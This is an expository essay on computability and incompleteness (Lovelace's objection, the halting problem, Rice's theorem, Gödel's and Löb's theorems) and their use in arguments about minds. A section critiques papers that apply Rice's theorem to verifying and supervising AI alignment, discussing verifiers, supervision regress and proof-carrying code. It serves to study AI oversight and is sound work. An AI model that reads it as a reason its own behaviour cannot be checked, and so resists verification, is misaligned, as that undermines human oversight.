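# Limits of fixed programs: whether a program can exceed its design or check its own work

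## The two claims about programs and the ideas needed to test them

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". People still quote her to argue that a computer can never go beyond its instructions. A second argument, about a century younger, is that there is a mathematical proof that no program can check its own work. People use both arguments to conclude that human minds, which are flexible and can catch their own mistakes, differ in kind from any program. Each argument combines several statements, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

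### Lovelace's sentence and its revival

Lovelace's Notes accompany her translation of a French article on the engine by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer. The famous sentence comes in the last of them, Note G, just after she warns against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. Her reason was that people tend to overrate a new thing at first and then undervalue it once they are disappointed.

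Lovelace herself had high expectations of the Analytical Engine. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, and it produced its tables by repeating additions. The Analytical Engine would take its operations from punched cards, as the Jacquard loom took its patterns, so a new set of cards would give it a new job. In Note A she supposed that if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form, the engine might compose music of any complexity. In Note F she pointed out that the engine could solve a problem nobody had solved before, as long as someone knew the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for its irregularities by hand. Only 101 agreed exactly from one calculation to another, and 14 differed even in sign. She expected the engine to remove such errors.

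She denied that the engine could anticipate "any analytical relations or truths". People had to supply the method. The famous sentence does not contain the word "only", though many readers remember it there. Taken alone, the sentence describes how much the engine can do. The restriction comes from the sentences before and after it.

The physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree did use the word "only" in a November 1946 letter to *The Times* protesting against the phrase "electronic brain". He wrote that the new machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2024, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*). Hartree later found Lovelace's Notes and cited them in his 1949 book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. *Can machines think?*, also by Gonçalves, reprints the passage, in which Hartree argued that the designer and the operator do all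 the thinking beforehand and the machine follows their instructions exactly, even where the instructions involve "judgment". He added that it might be possible to build equipment that could learn or "think for itself", but that the machines of the time did not seem to have that property.

Hartree cared about the contrast between machines and people. In a 1946 newspaper interview he warned that the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism", and Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, describes him as using Lovelace's notes to play down the idea that machines might acquire distinctively human abilities. His opponent, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), named the argument "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and answered it by pointing to machines that learn. The objection still has defenders. Writers at Mind Matters (2020), a news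 site about natural and artificial intelligence, asked whether Turing had refuted Lovelace and replied, "Not so far as we can see."

### The claim that programs cannot check their work

The second argument starts from theorems that Kurt Gödel, Turing and others proved in the 1930s. By 1950 it was familiar enough for Turing to list it as "the mathematical objection", which holds that the theorems prove "a disability of machines to which the human intellect is not subject". The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had made this kind of argument from Gödel's work at a Manchester seminar in October 1949.

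The engineer Robert J. Marks is a present-day defender. In a 2019 talk quoted by Mind Matters (2022), he began with the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. No program can do this. Salvo's *Cannot Compute* gives the related example of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever print the number 3. Marks moves quickly from such results to human beings. In the talk abstract *Non-Computable You*, Marks (2026) compares the limits of computers with the impossibility of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge, and concludes that AI will never have emotions, creativity or understanding.

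*The Halting Problem*, an essay in the online magazine VoegelinView, says more about checking. It argues that no algorithm (a step-by-step method) can settle its own validity, which takes an "external test", and that the halting problem proves "there is more to cognition than computation", with insight and intuition supplying what algorithms can't. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum was more careful in a proof he wrote in the style of Dr. Seuss, which appears in Empirical Zeal's *The Questions That Computers Can Never Answer* (2014). Its first line, "No general procedure for bug checks will do", rules out only a procedure that works for every program.

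### Programs, inputs, memory and specifications

A program is a finite list of instructions for a machine. A simple spelling checker, for example, might read the next word, look it up in a word list, underline it if it is missing, and repeat these steps until the text ends. Turing explained such lists by comparing the machine to a clerk who may not depart from a book of rules. In one coding he described, an instruction was a number. The number 6809430217 told the machine to add the contents of position 6809 to those of position 4302 and store the sum in position 4302. The final 17 stood for the operation. Other instructions depended on a condition. One told the machine to obey the instruction in position 6707 next if position 4505 contained 0, and otherwise to carry straight on. Conditions of this kind let a short list of instructions handle a long task, because the machine can repeat the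 same few instructions until something changes.

The input is what the program works on, which for the spelling checker is the text of a letter. Memory is where the machine keeps information, like the clerk's paper. Memory can change while the instructions stay the same. If a user tells the checker to accept the surname "Menabrea", the program adds the name to the word list in its memory. It will then treat the same letter differently, although nobody has rewritten an instruction. The checker is a fixed program, which means that its instructions do not change, although its data and memory may.

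A universal machine can carry out any program given to it as data. A phone is close to one in practice, since it can run a spelling checker, a chess game and a calculator that its makers may never have heard of. The Difference Engine was not universal, but Turing counted the Analytical Engine as universal, given enough storage and speed. Universality also matters to the second claim, because a program that checks programs must take them as input, and one of them could be a copy of itself.

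A specification is a statement of what a program is supposed to do. The spelling checker is correct if the specification is "underline every word that is not on the list", but not if it is "underline every mistake", because it will pass "form" where the writer meant "from". Turing made a similar distinction between errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design, and errors of conclusion, in which the machine can work exactly as designed and still give a false answer. Lovelace had already allowed for the second kind when she wrote that, even if the mechanism never slips, "the cards may give it wrong orders". Checking a program or an answer means comparing it with a specification, so "check" has no definite meaning until someone says which specification applies.

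### Formal systems, proof and consistency

Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems. A formal system has axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements. The axioms and rules are so exact that a program can check whether a proof follows them.

A toy version shows how this works. Write each number as a row of x's, so that three is "xxx". Let the axioms be "xx is even" and "x is not even". The single rule allows anyone who has a statement about a row to add two x's to that row. A proof is then a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from an earlier one by the rule. The proof that six is even has three lines:

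1. xx is even.
2. xxxx is even.
3. xxxxxx is even.

A program can check this proof by comparing rows of x's, with no information about what "even" means.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The toy system is consistent. Adding "xxx is even" as a third axiom would make it inconsistent, because the rule already turns "x is not even" into "xxx is not even". Consistency is a weaker condition than truth. A system that started from "x is even" and "xx is not even" would never contradict itself, but it would be wrong about every number. The VoegelinView essay blurs this difference by defining a consistent system as one in which everything provable is true.

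Formal systems differ from programs, but a program can print every statement that a given system proves, one after another. Turing noted that anyone who wants to use Gödel's theorem against machines first needs some such way to translate between systems and programs.

### Six versions of the two claims

The claim that a program can do only what its designer built it to do has three versions:

- (a) Everything a program does follows from its code and its input.
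- (b) A program does only the tasks its designer had in mind.
- (c) A program cannot outdo or surprise its designer.

The claim that programs cannot check their own work has three more:

- (d) No program can check all programs.
- (e) No program can check itself.
- (f) No program can check a given piece of its own output.

Hartree's 1946 letter comes closest to (a). Turing gave a small example of (a), a wheel that clicks round through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one position. Anyone who knows where the wheel is and how the lever will move can work out everything that follows. For larger programs, whatever is in memory at the start has to count as input. The results of chance also have to count, since Turing described machines with an instruction to throw a die and store the result.

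The "designer" in (b) and (c) is best taken as whoever wrote the program, because the builder of a universal machine may have had no particular task in mind. Turing thought people came to believe something like (b) because each machine they saw seemed useless for any purpose slightly different from its own. He also recorded two common forms of (c), that a machine can never "do anything really new" and that it can never "take us by surprise". Lovelace's remark about anticipating truths is close to these. Pullum's verse and Marks's example are both statements of (d). The "external test" in the VoegelinView essay sounds more like (e) or (f), although the theorem it cites in support is about (d).

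None of the six versions mentions people. A version supports the contrast with human minds only if it is true of programs and false of people, and showing that it is false of people requires separate evidence.

### The spelling checker and its manual

Suppose the designer of the spelling checker also writes its manual, reads it twice, decides it has no mistakes and then runs the checker on it. The checker underlines "recieve" on page 40. This is consistent with (a), because the word is not on the list and the instructions are to underline such words. But the program has also found an error that its designer missed and did not expect. If "outdo" and "surprise" have their ordinary meanings, (c) rules this out. Anyone who wants to keep (c) will have to give those words a stronger meaning and state it.

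Version (b) depends instead on how one describes a task. Suppose the designer meant the checker for letters and manuals, but a colleague gives it a file of passwords to find the weak ones that are ordinary dictionary words, which the checker does not flag. The code has not changed, so this does not affect (a). But people who agree about every step the program took could still disagree about whether this is a new task or a new use of the old one.

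Now suppose the checker has a button that replaces each underlined word with the nearest word on the list. The designer presses it, and the program saves a corrected manual. The designer can run the checker again on this file, which is the program's own output, to test whether every word in it is on the list. This is the sort of job (f) is about. The check still depends on the specification. If "accomodate" got into the list by accident, the second run will approve it just as the first did, while a person with a printed dictionary might catch it.

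Version (e) concerns a much bigger job. To check itself, the spelling checker would have to establish that it underlines the right words in every possible text. Finding no misspellings in its manual would not establish that. Running it on its own code would not help either, because it would only look for misspelled words. A program built to examine programs might attempt the job on its own code, but according to (e), even that program could not succeed. A closely related question is whether a formal system can prove its own consistency.

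Version (d) is about a single tool that would take any program, such as a spelling checker, a payroll system or a chess game, along with a specification, and always answer correctly whether the program meets it. The lack of such a tool would not by itself settle (e), because a particular program might still be able to verify itself. Similarly, a negative answer to (e) would not settle (f), because a program that could not verify its behaviour on every possible text might still be able to check its work on a single page.

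## Theorems on programs that check other programs

The tool described in version (d), which would take any program and any specification and always answer correctly, cannot exist. The proof goes back to a 1936 paper by Turing and needs only the simple specification "this program eventually stops". No tool can always answer correctly for this specification, so no tool can do so for every specification.

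A program halts if it stops after finitely many steps. The spelling checker halts when it reaches the end of the text. A program whose only instruction is "go back to the start" never halts. Running a program and waiting can't show that it will never halt because, as Marks points out in his book *Non-Computable You*, a program that has run for a year might still stop five seconds later.

### The halting proof

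Suppose that H is a perfect halting checker. It takes the text of any program and an input for that program, and after a finite time it correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".

The University of Strathclyde's course page *CS208 Logic & Algorithms* notes that there is an easy solution if H doesn't always have to answer. H can run the program and answer "true" if it halts. This checker makes no mistakes, but it gives no answer about any program that runs forever.

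With H in hand, a programmer could write another program, D. Its input is the text of some program p, and it does the following:

1. Use H to find out whether p halts when p's input is its own text.
2. If H answers "halts", go round an empty loop forever.
3. If H answers "runs forever", stop.

D can be given its own text as input, because that text is data like any other. In step 1, H must then output whether D halts on its own text, which is the run in progress. If H outputs "halts", D goes into its loop and runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Both outputs are wrong and H has no others, which contradicts the assumption that H is perfect, so no perfect H exists.

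Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, trace this kind of self-reference back to the ancient liar's paradox, "this statement is false". But no real program behaves paradoxically, because D would have to contain a perfect H, and no perfect H can exist.

The proof does not depend on how H works. The same three steps apply whether H searches for proofs, consults a huge table or learns from examples, no matter how fast the computer is.

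### A blind spot for every checker

A practical checker doesn't have to give an answer for every program. Suppose the checker C is always right when it answers "halts" or "runs forever", but may never answer for some programs. We can build D as before, with C in place of H, and run D on its own text.

If C output "halts", D would loop forever, and if C output "runs forever", D would stop. Either output would be wrong, and C is never wrong, so C outputs nothing. D therefore waits in step 1 forever. The construction thus produces a specific program that runs forever, and C never reports that it does.

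Given the text of C, anyone can mechanically write out the program that C misses. UNC's course handout *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011) applies the same construction to a system of logic instead of C. It defines a machine that halts if the logic proves that the machine runs forever, and otherwise runs forever. If the logic proves only true statements, the machine does run forever, and the logic cannot prove that it does. This result is closely related to Gödel's theorem about formal systems.

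Adding the line "if the program is D, answer 'runs forever'" to C gives a new checker that still never errs and covers one more program. But the recipe that produced D from C also works on the new checker and yields another program that it misses. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) explains why no finite number of added lines is enough. If a formal system left only finitely many halting questions open, a programmer could add their answers as special cases and have a perfect H, which can't exist.

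A person who follows the reasoning and knows that C never errs can see that D runs forever. Some philosophers base an argument about human minds on this, and the argument depends heavily on the person knowing that C never errs.

### Rice's theorem and the number 3

The same limit applies to questions other than halting. Marks's example in Salvo is a checker that must determine whether any given program will ever print the number 3. Such a checker is also impossible, and the proof takes only a few lines.

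For any program p and input x, we can write a program W that runs p on x with p's printing switched off, then prints 3 if that run finishes. W prints 3 exactly when p halts on x. A perfect checker for printing 3 could therefore determine whether p halts on x by checking W. No program can do this for every p and x, so no program can be a perfect checker for printing 3.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, known as Rice's theorem. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

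The proof follows the same pattern. Suppose that a program that never gives any output lacks the property. (If it has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.) Let q be a program that has the property. For any p and x, let W be the program that, on input y, runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs q on y. If p halts on x, W computes exactly what q computes, so W has the property. If p never halts on x, W never gives any output, so W lacks it. A perfect checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

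*Rice's theorem*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, sketches a second proof. It uses a lemma that any mechanical way of rewriting programs that always finishes leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. A perfect checker for some property could be used to rewrite every program that has the property into one fixed program that lacks it, and every other program into one that has it. This rewriting would change the behaviour of every program, which the lemma rules out.

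Rice's theorem applies to what programs compute, not how they are written. A program can decide whether another program has fewer than 100 lines or contains the instruction PRINT. It can also decide whether a program stops within 1,000 steps, by running it for 1,000 steps. But "underlines every word that is not on the list" describes what a program computes, so no tool can pick out exactly the programs that meet even this simple specification.

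### Marks's step from programs to people

Marks states the theorem correctly. In the Salvo article he grants that a program whose first line is "PRINT 3" is an easy case, but stresses that the checker must work for all possible programs. In the book he calls "arbitrary" a key word.

He then argues that computers can only carry out algorithms, and that the halting problem proves some tasks have no algorithm. Future computers will have the same limit, he says, because of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (Turing's simple model of a computer, with a tape and a table of rules) can compute anything that any step-by-step method can. He concludes that AI will never have creativity, understanding or sentience, because these have no algorithm.

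Most computer scientists would accept everything up to the sentence about creativity. The conclusion depends on that sentence, which neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's supports. The fact that some tasks have no algorithm does not imply that a particular human ability is one of them. In Mind Matters News' interview *AI*, Marks makes the connection by saying that the non-algorithmic aspect "translates to human abilities", and gives examples.

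Marks's example for sentience is taste. He argues that nobody can convey the taste of a peach (in the book, a lemon) to a man born without taste or smell, so nobody could write a program that duplicates it. Whether or not this is a good argument about experience, it does not depend on Turing's proof. It also conflates what people cannot explain with what programs cannot compute. The halting problem is easy to explain, but no program can solve it. People can hardly say how they recognise faces, yet Marks lists face recognition among the things AI does better or faster than people.

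Marks draws a second doubtful conclusion from the lack of a general halting checker. He correctly explains that such a checker would settle many famous conjectures. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can try the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception. If a perfect checker showed that this program runs forever, the conjecture would be true. Another example is Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime between consecutive squares. Marks writes that halting oracles don't exist "so, to date, Legendre's conjecture remains unproven". The "so" is a mistake, because a proof about prime numbers could settle the conjecture without a halting checker.

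Another of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's language model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified it within about a day. A program that searches for an exception to the hypothesis will therefore run forever, but settling this one case does not make the halting problem decidable in general.

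### One program and all programs

"Undecidable" describes a class of questions and makes no sense for a single one. For example, suppose a program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and halts if it finds one. Of two simple checkers, one that always prints "halts" and one that always prints "runs forever", one must be right about this program. Poonen notes that an algorithm that answers the question correctly therefore exists, even if nobody knows which one it is.

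Only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable. A single question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, is decidable because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. This follows from the definition of "undecidable", though it doesn't help anyone find out whether the conjecture is true. The same argument works for any finite list of questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, includes it in an appendix: a list of ν yes-or-no questions has only 2^ν possible sets of answers, one of which is correct, and a program could print that set.

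A single halting question can still be open in another sense, because a particular formal system may be unable to prove either answer, though a stronger system may settle it. A question can also stay open because the mathematics is hard. For example, researchers don't yet know which Turing machine with six internal states and two symbols runs longest from a blank tape before halting. There are finitely many such machines, so a correct table of which ones halt exists, but nobody has it.

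According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the discovery in June 2024 of one such machine, called Antihydra, showed that completing the search requires solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody knew in 2024 whether this was true. In October 2026 a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин*, described a system from Google DeepMind and Cambridge University, based on the language model Gemini, that found rules for 11 of these machines and proved them in Lean. The rules compress many steps of a machine's run into one. It is still unknown whether the 11 machines halt.

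An infinite class of questions may be decidable even when a similar class is not. Koymans and Pagano discuss polynomial equations that have to be solved in whole numbers. No program can decide for all of them whether a solution exists, but mathematicians have methods for many special kinds, and they widely believe that an algorithm exists for equations in two unknowns. Poonen gives two examples that involve multiplying matrices (square tables of whole numbers) from a list, in any order and with repeats. No program can decide for every list of three-by-three matrices whether some product consists entirely of zeros, but a program can decide whether a list yields only finitely many different products.

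### Checkers that refuse some good programs

It is easy to prove that the spelling checker halts on every text. Each round uses up one word, the text has finitely many words, and looking up a word in a finite list takes finitely many steps. The proof covers infinitely many possible inputs, and nobody has to run the program.

The same reasoning shows that some checkers must stop. A program that checks proofs in the toy system for even numbers, for example, has only finitely many lines to compare. Programmers can also prove properties of checkers other than stopping. According to Mint, two of the checkers that examined the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

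Type systems, which programmers use every day, are also sound checkers. They check that a program never applies an operation to the wrong kind of data, such as adding 1 to a word. Suppose a program sets v to the number 5 if 7 is odd, and to the word "five" otherwise, and then adds 1 to v. The program is safe, because 7 is odd. A simple type checker will reject it anyway, because it examines both branches without working out which one will run, so the programmer has to rewrite the program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because the checker approves many safe programs but not all of them.

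Another approach is to restrict the language. Suppose programs in a language can repeat instructions only by using loops, and must set the number of repetitions before each loop begins. Every program in this language halts, so a perfect halting checker for it can always print "halts".

A language in which every program halts leaves out at least one useful program that also always halts, its own interpreter. The interpreter takes any program in the language, together with an input, and runs it. It always halts because the programs it runs always halt. If somebody could write it in the language, they could also write a program K that takes a program's text, runs that program on its own text, and adds 1 to the result. Running K on K would give a number equal to itself plus 1, which is impossible.

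The halting proof concerns programs with unlimited memory, but real computers have limited memory. If everything affecting a machine's next step fits into n bits, and the machine receives no new input or random numbers once it has started, it has at most 2^n different states. If it runs for 2^n steps without halting, it must have repeated a state, so it will cycle forever. A larger machine can therefore always determine correctly whether it halts by simulating it and counting the steps. This takes a little over twice the memory, for a copy of the n bits and a counter.

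For 20 bits the count goes up to about a million, which a computer can handle easily. For 300 bits, enough to store about 38 characters of text, it goes up to about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So the finite size of real machines makes the check possible in principle, but it often takes too much work to carry out. The proof about the spelling checker avoids that work by following the structure of the program instead of going through the states one by one.

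### A 2026 argument about AI alignment

Several researchers have applied these theorems to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act within limits that people set. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) started from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a given alignment test. Their conclusion, a version of the restricted-language approach, was that developers should build a guarantee of alignment into the model's architecture and choose designs that always reach a final state in finitely many steps.

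*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues that it is mathematically impossible for a system to be both truly general and verifiably safe. AGI here means a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without limit. The paper defines an alignment property as a set of safe input-output behaviours that includes at least one behaviour and excludes at least one. A universal verifier must decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour is in that set.

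With these definitions, the first result follows immediately from Rice's theorem. The same proof would work for other properties, such as printing 3. The result concerns deciding safety across all systems. For a single fixed, finite system, the paper accepts that exhaustive search can decide safety, though the search may take far too long in the worst case. Yet it concludes that certifying "a fixed, sufficiently expressive AGI" is impossible, which Rice's theorem does not show for any particular system.

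Even if a system can carry out any computation, some facts about its behavior can be easy to prove. For example, a universal machine could have a final stage that changes every 3 to a 4 before printing. The machine could still carry out any computation, with results written in letters if necessary, and it would be trivial to prove that it never prints a 3.

Gumbau Mezquita answers Melo and colleagues with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. The paper concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. But the theorem is about deciding infinitely many statements with one program. A particular statement about structures of every finite size may still have an easy proof, as "the spelling checker halts on texts of every length"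 does.

The second half of the paper models a system that rewrites itself as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. It considers rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one and that meet some technical conditions. For these rules, it proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. This theorem is sound. The paper then infers that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even when the current program is known to be safe.

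The paper's own example shows that the inference fails. In that example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input. The rule produces a successor that keeps the program's answer for input 0 and runs forever on every other input, so every successor is unsafe. A one-line program that always prints "it will become unsafe" therefore gives the right forecast for any safe program. The hard part of the original question was deciding whether the present program is safe, which the inference assumes is known.

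The paper also claims that a lasting certificate is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. A counterexample uses the same meaning of "safe". Each successor first runs the present program on input 0. If that run answers 0 or never finishes, the successor never answers on any input. If it gives any other answer, the successor runs the present program on its own input and adds 1 to the result. This rule meets the paper's conditions, since it turns the program that always answers 0 into one that never answers. If the first program always answers 1, the next always answers 2, the one after that always answers 3, and so on. Every version is provably safe, but the behaviour never stops changing.

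The paper's points about testing are stronger. If a verifier checks a system's behaviour only on a finite set of inputs, some system will behave perfectly on those inputs and badly on the next one, and adding more tests each time the system changes doesn't remove the problem. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier that reads the code doesn't need to inspect them all, just as the halting proof for the spelling checker is finite and covers every text.

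The paper's argument about supervision has a similar problem. It holds that any adequate supervisor of an AGI must itself be an AGI, which would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Yet the paper also describes proof-carrying code, in which the system must attach a proof of safety to each action and a small, fast checker tests the proof. The drawback it gives is that the system cannot carry out some safe actions because their proofs are too complex. Type systems have the same sort of limitation, and programmers put up with it. Defining "safe" precisely for an AI system may be the harder task, and the paper's theorems assume that such a definition already exists.

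## Theorems on systems that vouch for themselves

A safety proof is worth little if the axioms and rules behind it contradict each other, so it would be useful if a formal system could prove its own consistency. In 1931 Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem that a large class of systems cannot do this. People who hold version (e), that no program can check itself, often have this theorem in mind. It builds on his first theorem, which is about statements that a system can neither prove nor disprove.

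The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a formal system for reasoning about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Besides a few basic axioms, PA has an induction axiom for each property its language can express. The axiom is that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily recognise them.

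### Turning statements into numbers

PA's statements are about whole numbers, so Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number to get statements about proofs. O'Connor (2005), in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, packed two numbers into one by coding the pair (a, b) as a plus the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a + b. The pair (1, 2) becomes 1 + (1 + 2 + 3) = 7, and no other pair becomes 7. O'Connor numbered the kinds of symbol and paired each number with the codes of the parts that follow it. Repeated pairing turns a formula of any length into one number, and does the same for a proof, which is a list of formulas.

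Checking a proof is then a calculation. "The number n codes a proof of the statement with code m" is a statement about whole numbers, and for any particular n and m, PA can prove or refute it by working through the calculation.

Gödel also needed a statement about its own code. Take this formula F, which has a blank in two places for the same number:

"PA does not prove the statement you get by putting the number __ into the blanks of the formula with code __."

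F has a code, f. Putting f into the blanks of F gives a statement, G. G is about the statement you get by putting f into the blanks of the formula with code f. That formula is F, so the statement is G itself. G is therefore true exactly when PA does not prove G, and PA can prove this equivalence.

### The first theorem

Suppose PA proved G. The proof would have a code number, and PA could verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of G. So PA would prove "PA proves G". But G is equivalent to "PA does not prove G", so PA would prove that as well. A consistent system never proves both, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

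If PA proved the negation of G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, and PA can prove this for 0, 1, 2 and so on, one at a time. PA would then prove that some number has a property while also disproving it for each particular number. This is not strictly a contradiction, so Gödel had to assume that it does not happen. In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which it is enough to assume that PA is consistent.

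Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, state exact conditions for the first theorem. In plain words:

- A program can recognise the system's axioms.
- The system can add, multiply and compare particular numbers.
- Whenever the system proves that some number passes a mechanical test, some number really does. (With Rosser's sentence, consistency can replace this.)

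The conditions of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem are necessary. A system that takes every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom is consistent and settles every statement of arithmetic. O'Connor notes that the theorem does not apply to this system because it cannot express which statements are its axioms. The theorem also does not apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that this weaker system settles every statement in its language.

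Anyone who knows that PA is consistent can conclude that G is true, and J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose based an argument about human minds on this fact.

### The second theorem

The statement "PA is consistent" also has a version about numbers, "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", written Con(PA). The argument above showed that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G. It used only facts about calculations and codes, and PA can carry out the whole argument. PA therefore proves "if Con(PA), then G". If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G. A consistent PA does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(PA) either.

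Most of the work lies in showing that PA can carry out the argument. Write "□P" for "the system proves P". The system needs three properties:

1. If it proves P, it also proves □P.
2. It proves that if □(P implies Q) and □P, then □Q.
3. It proves that if □P, then □□P.

The second theorem therefore needs more arithmetic than the first. Saitou and Noguchi require the system to be consistent, to have axioms a program can recognise, and to have at least a limited form of induction.

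Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, compares the definitions needed just to state the second theorem to a computer program many pages long. He began the project because a logician had suggested that nobody had proved the theorem rigorously, and he found errors and omissions in the careful exposition he followed. His proof of the second theorem was the first to be checked by a program. It used a theory of finite sets, and in September 2024 Saitou and Noguchi used Lean to complete a proof within arithmetic. Some people cite the theorem to belittle what programs can check, but its most carefully checked proofs are the ones checked by programs.

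### Why a system's own certificate would be worthless

Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency therefore does not show that the system is consistent. Where the second incompleteness theorem applies, such a proof would show that the system is inconsistent.

The theorem matters mainly because it undermines a hope of the mathematician David Hilbert. In the 1920s he wanted to prove the consistency of powerful theories using only simple reasoning that nobody doubted. Such a proof would have been reassuring because it would have relied on more trustworthy reasoning than the theories themselves use. But if PA cannot prove its own consistency, then neither PA nor any weaker part of it can prove the consistency of a stronger theory that contains PA. Paulson describes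 this as the end of Hilbert's hope.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result. If a system proves the statement "if this system can prove P, then P is true", it also proves P. The theorem needs the same kind of conditions as Gödel's second theorem.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if it can prove Goldbach's conjecture. This is surprising because proving the implication seems to require no facts about primes.

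A short proof uses Gödel's second theorem. Suppose a system S proves "if S proves P, then P". Let S* be S with "P is false" as an extra axiom.

1. S* proves that S does not prove P, because otherwise P would be true.
2. If S does not prove P, adding "P is false" cannot create a contradiction. S* can follow this reasoning too, so S* proves that S* is consistent.
3. By the second theorem, S* must be inconsistent.
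4. Adding "P is false" to S therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that S proves P.

Suppose PA could prove, for every statement P, that if PA proves P, then P is true. This would include the case where P is 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem PA would prove 0 = 1. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the implication as a system's "trust" in itself about P, and concludes that a proof system can have this trust only when it can already prove P.

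### What a system can prove about its own proofs

Löb's theorem concerns the claim that some proof of P, not yet seen, would be reliable. But for any particular number t, PA proves "if t codes a proof of P, then P". If t codes such a proof, then PA proves P, and the implication follows. If it does not, PA can show this by calculation, and the implication holds because its first half is false. A system can therefore check and use any given proof of its own. Version (f) is about this kind of job, which the incompleteness theorems do not rule out.

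For each finite set of its own axioms, PA can also prove that the set is consistent. The same holds for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so if PA contained a contradiction, some finite set of its axioms would too. PA could therefore prove its own consistency if it could prove the general statement that every finite set of its axioms is consistent. It can prove that for every such set there is a PA proof of the set's consistency. But concluding that every set is consistent requires the assumption that what PA proves is true, and Löb's theorem shows that PA cannot prove this assumption if it is consistent.

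A stronger system can often prove a weaker one consistent. O'Connor proved PA consistent using the logic of the proof assistant Coq. A simpler way is to add Con(PA) to PA as an axiom. The new system proves in one line that PA is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency without another axiom, which creates a new system with the same limitation. Each system in such a series proves the previous one consistent, and the consistency of the last one always needs support from outside that system. In practice people stop when they find the axioms convincing.

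### Artemov's challenge

In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that the usual summary of Gödel's second theorem, that no system can prove its own consistency, is wrong. He accepts Gödel's mathematics but disputes whether Con(PA) is the right translation of "PA is consistent". On his view, consistency is a series of statements, one for each possible proof: proof number 0 does not end in 0 = 1, proof number 1 does not, and so on.

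Artemov describes a program that takes any PA proof d and writes another PA proof showing that d does not end in 0 = 1. The program first finds how complex the statements in d are. PA cannot define truth for all its own statements, but it can for statements up to any fixed complexity. The new proof uses such a definition to show that the axioms in d are true and that each step preserves truth, so d does not end in 0 = 1, which is false. PA also proves that the program always succeeds. Artemov calls the program and the proof that it always succeeds a selector proof, and he counts the pair as a proof in PA that PA is consistent.

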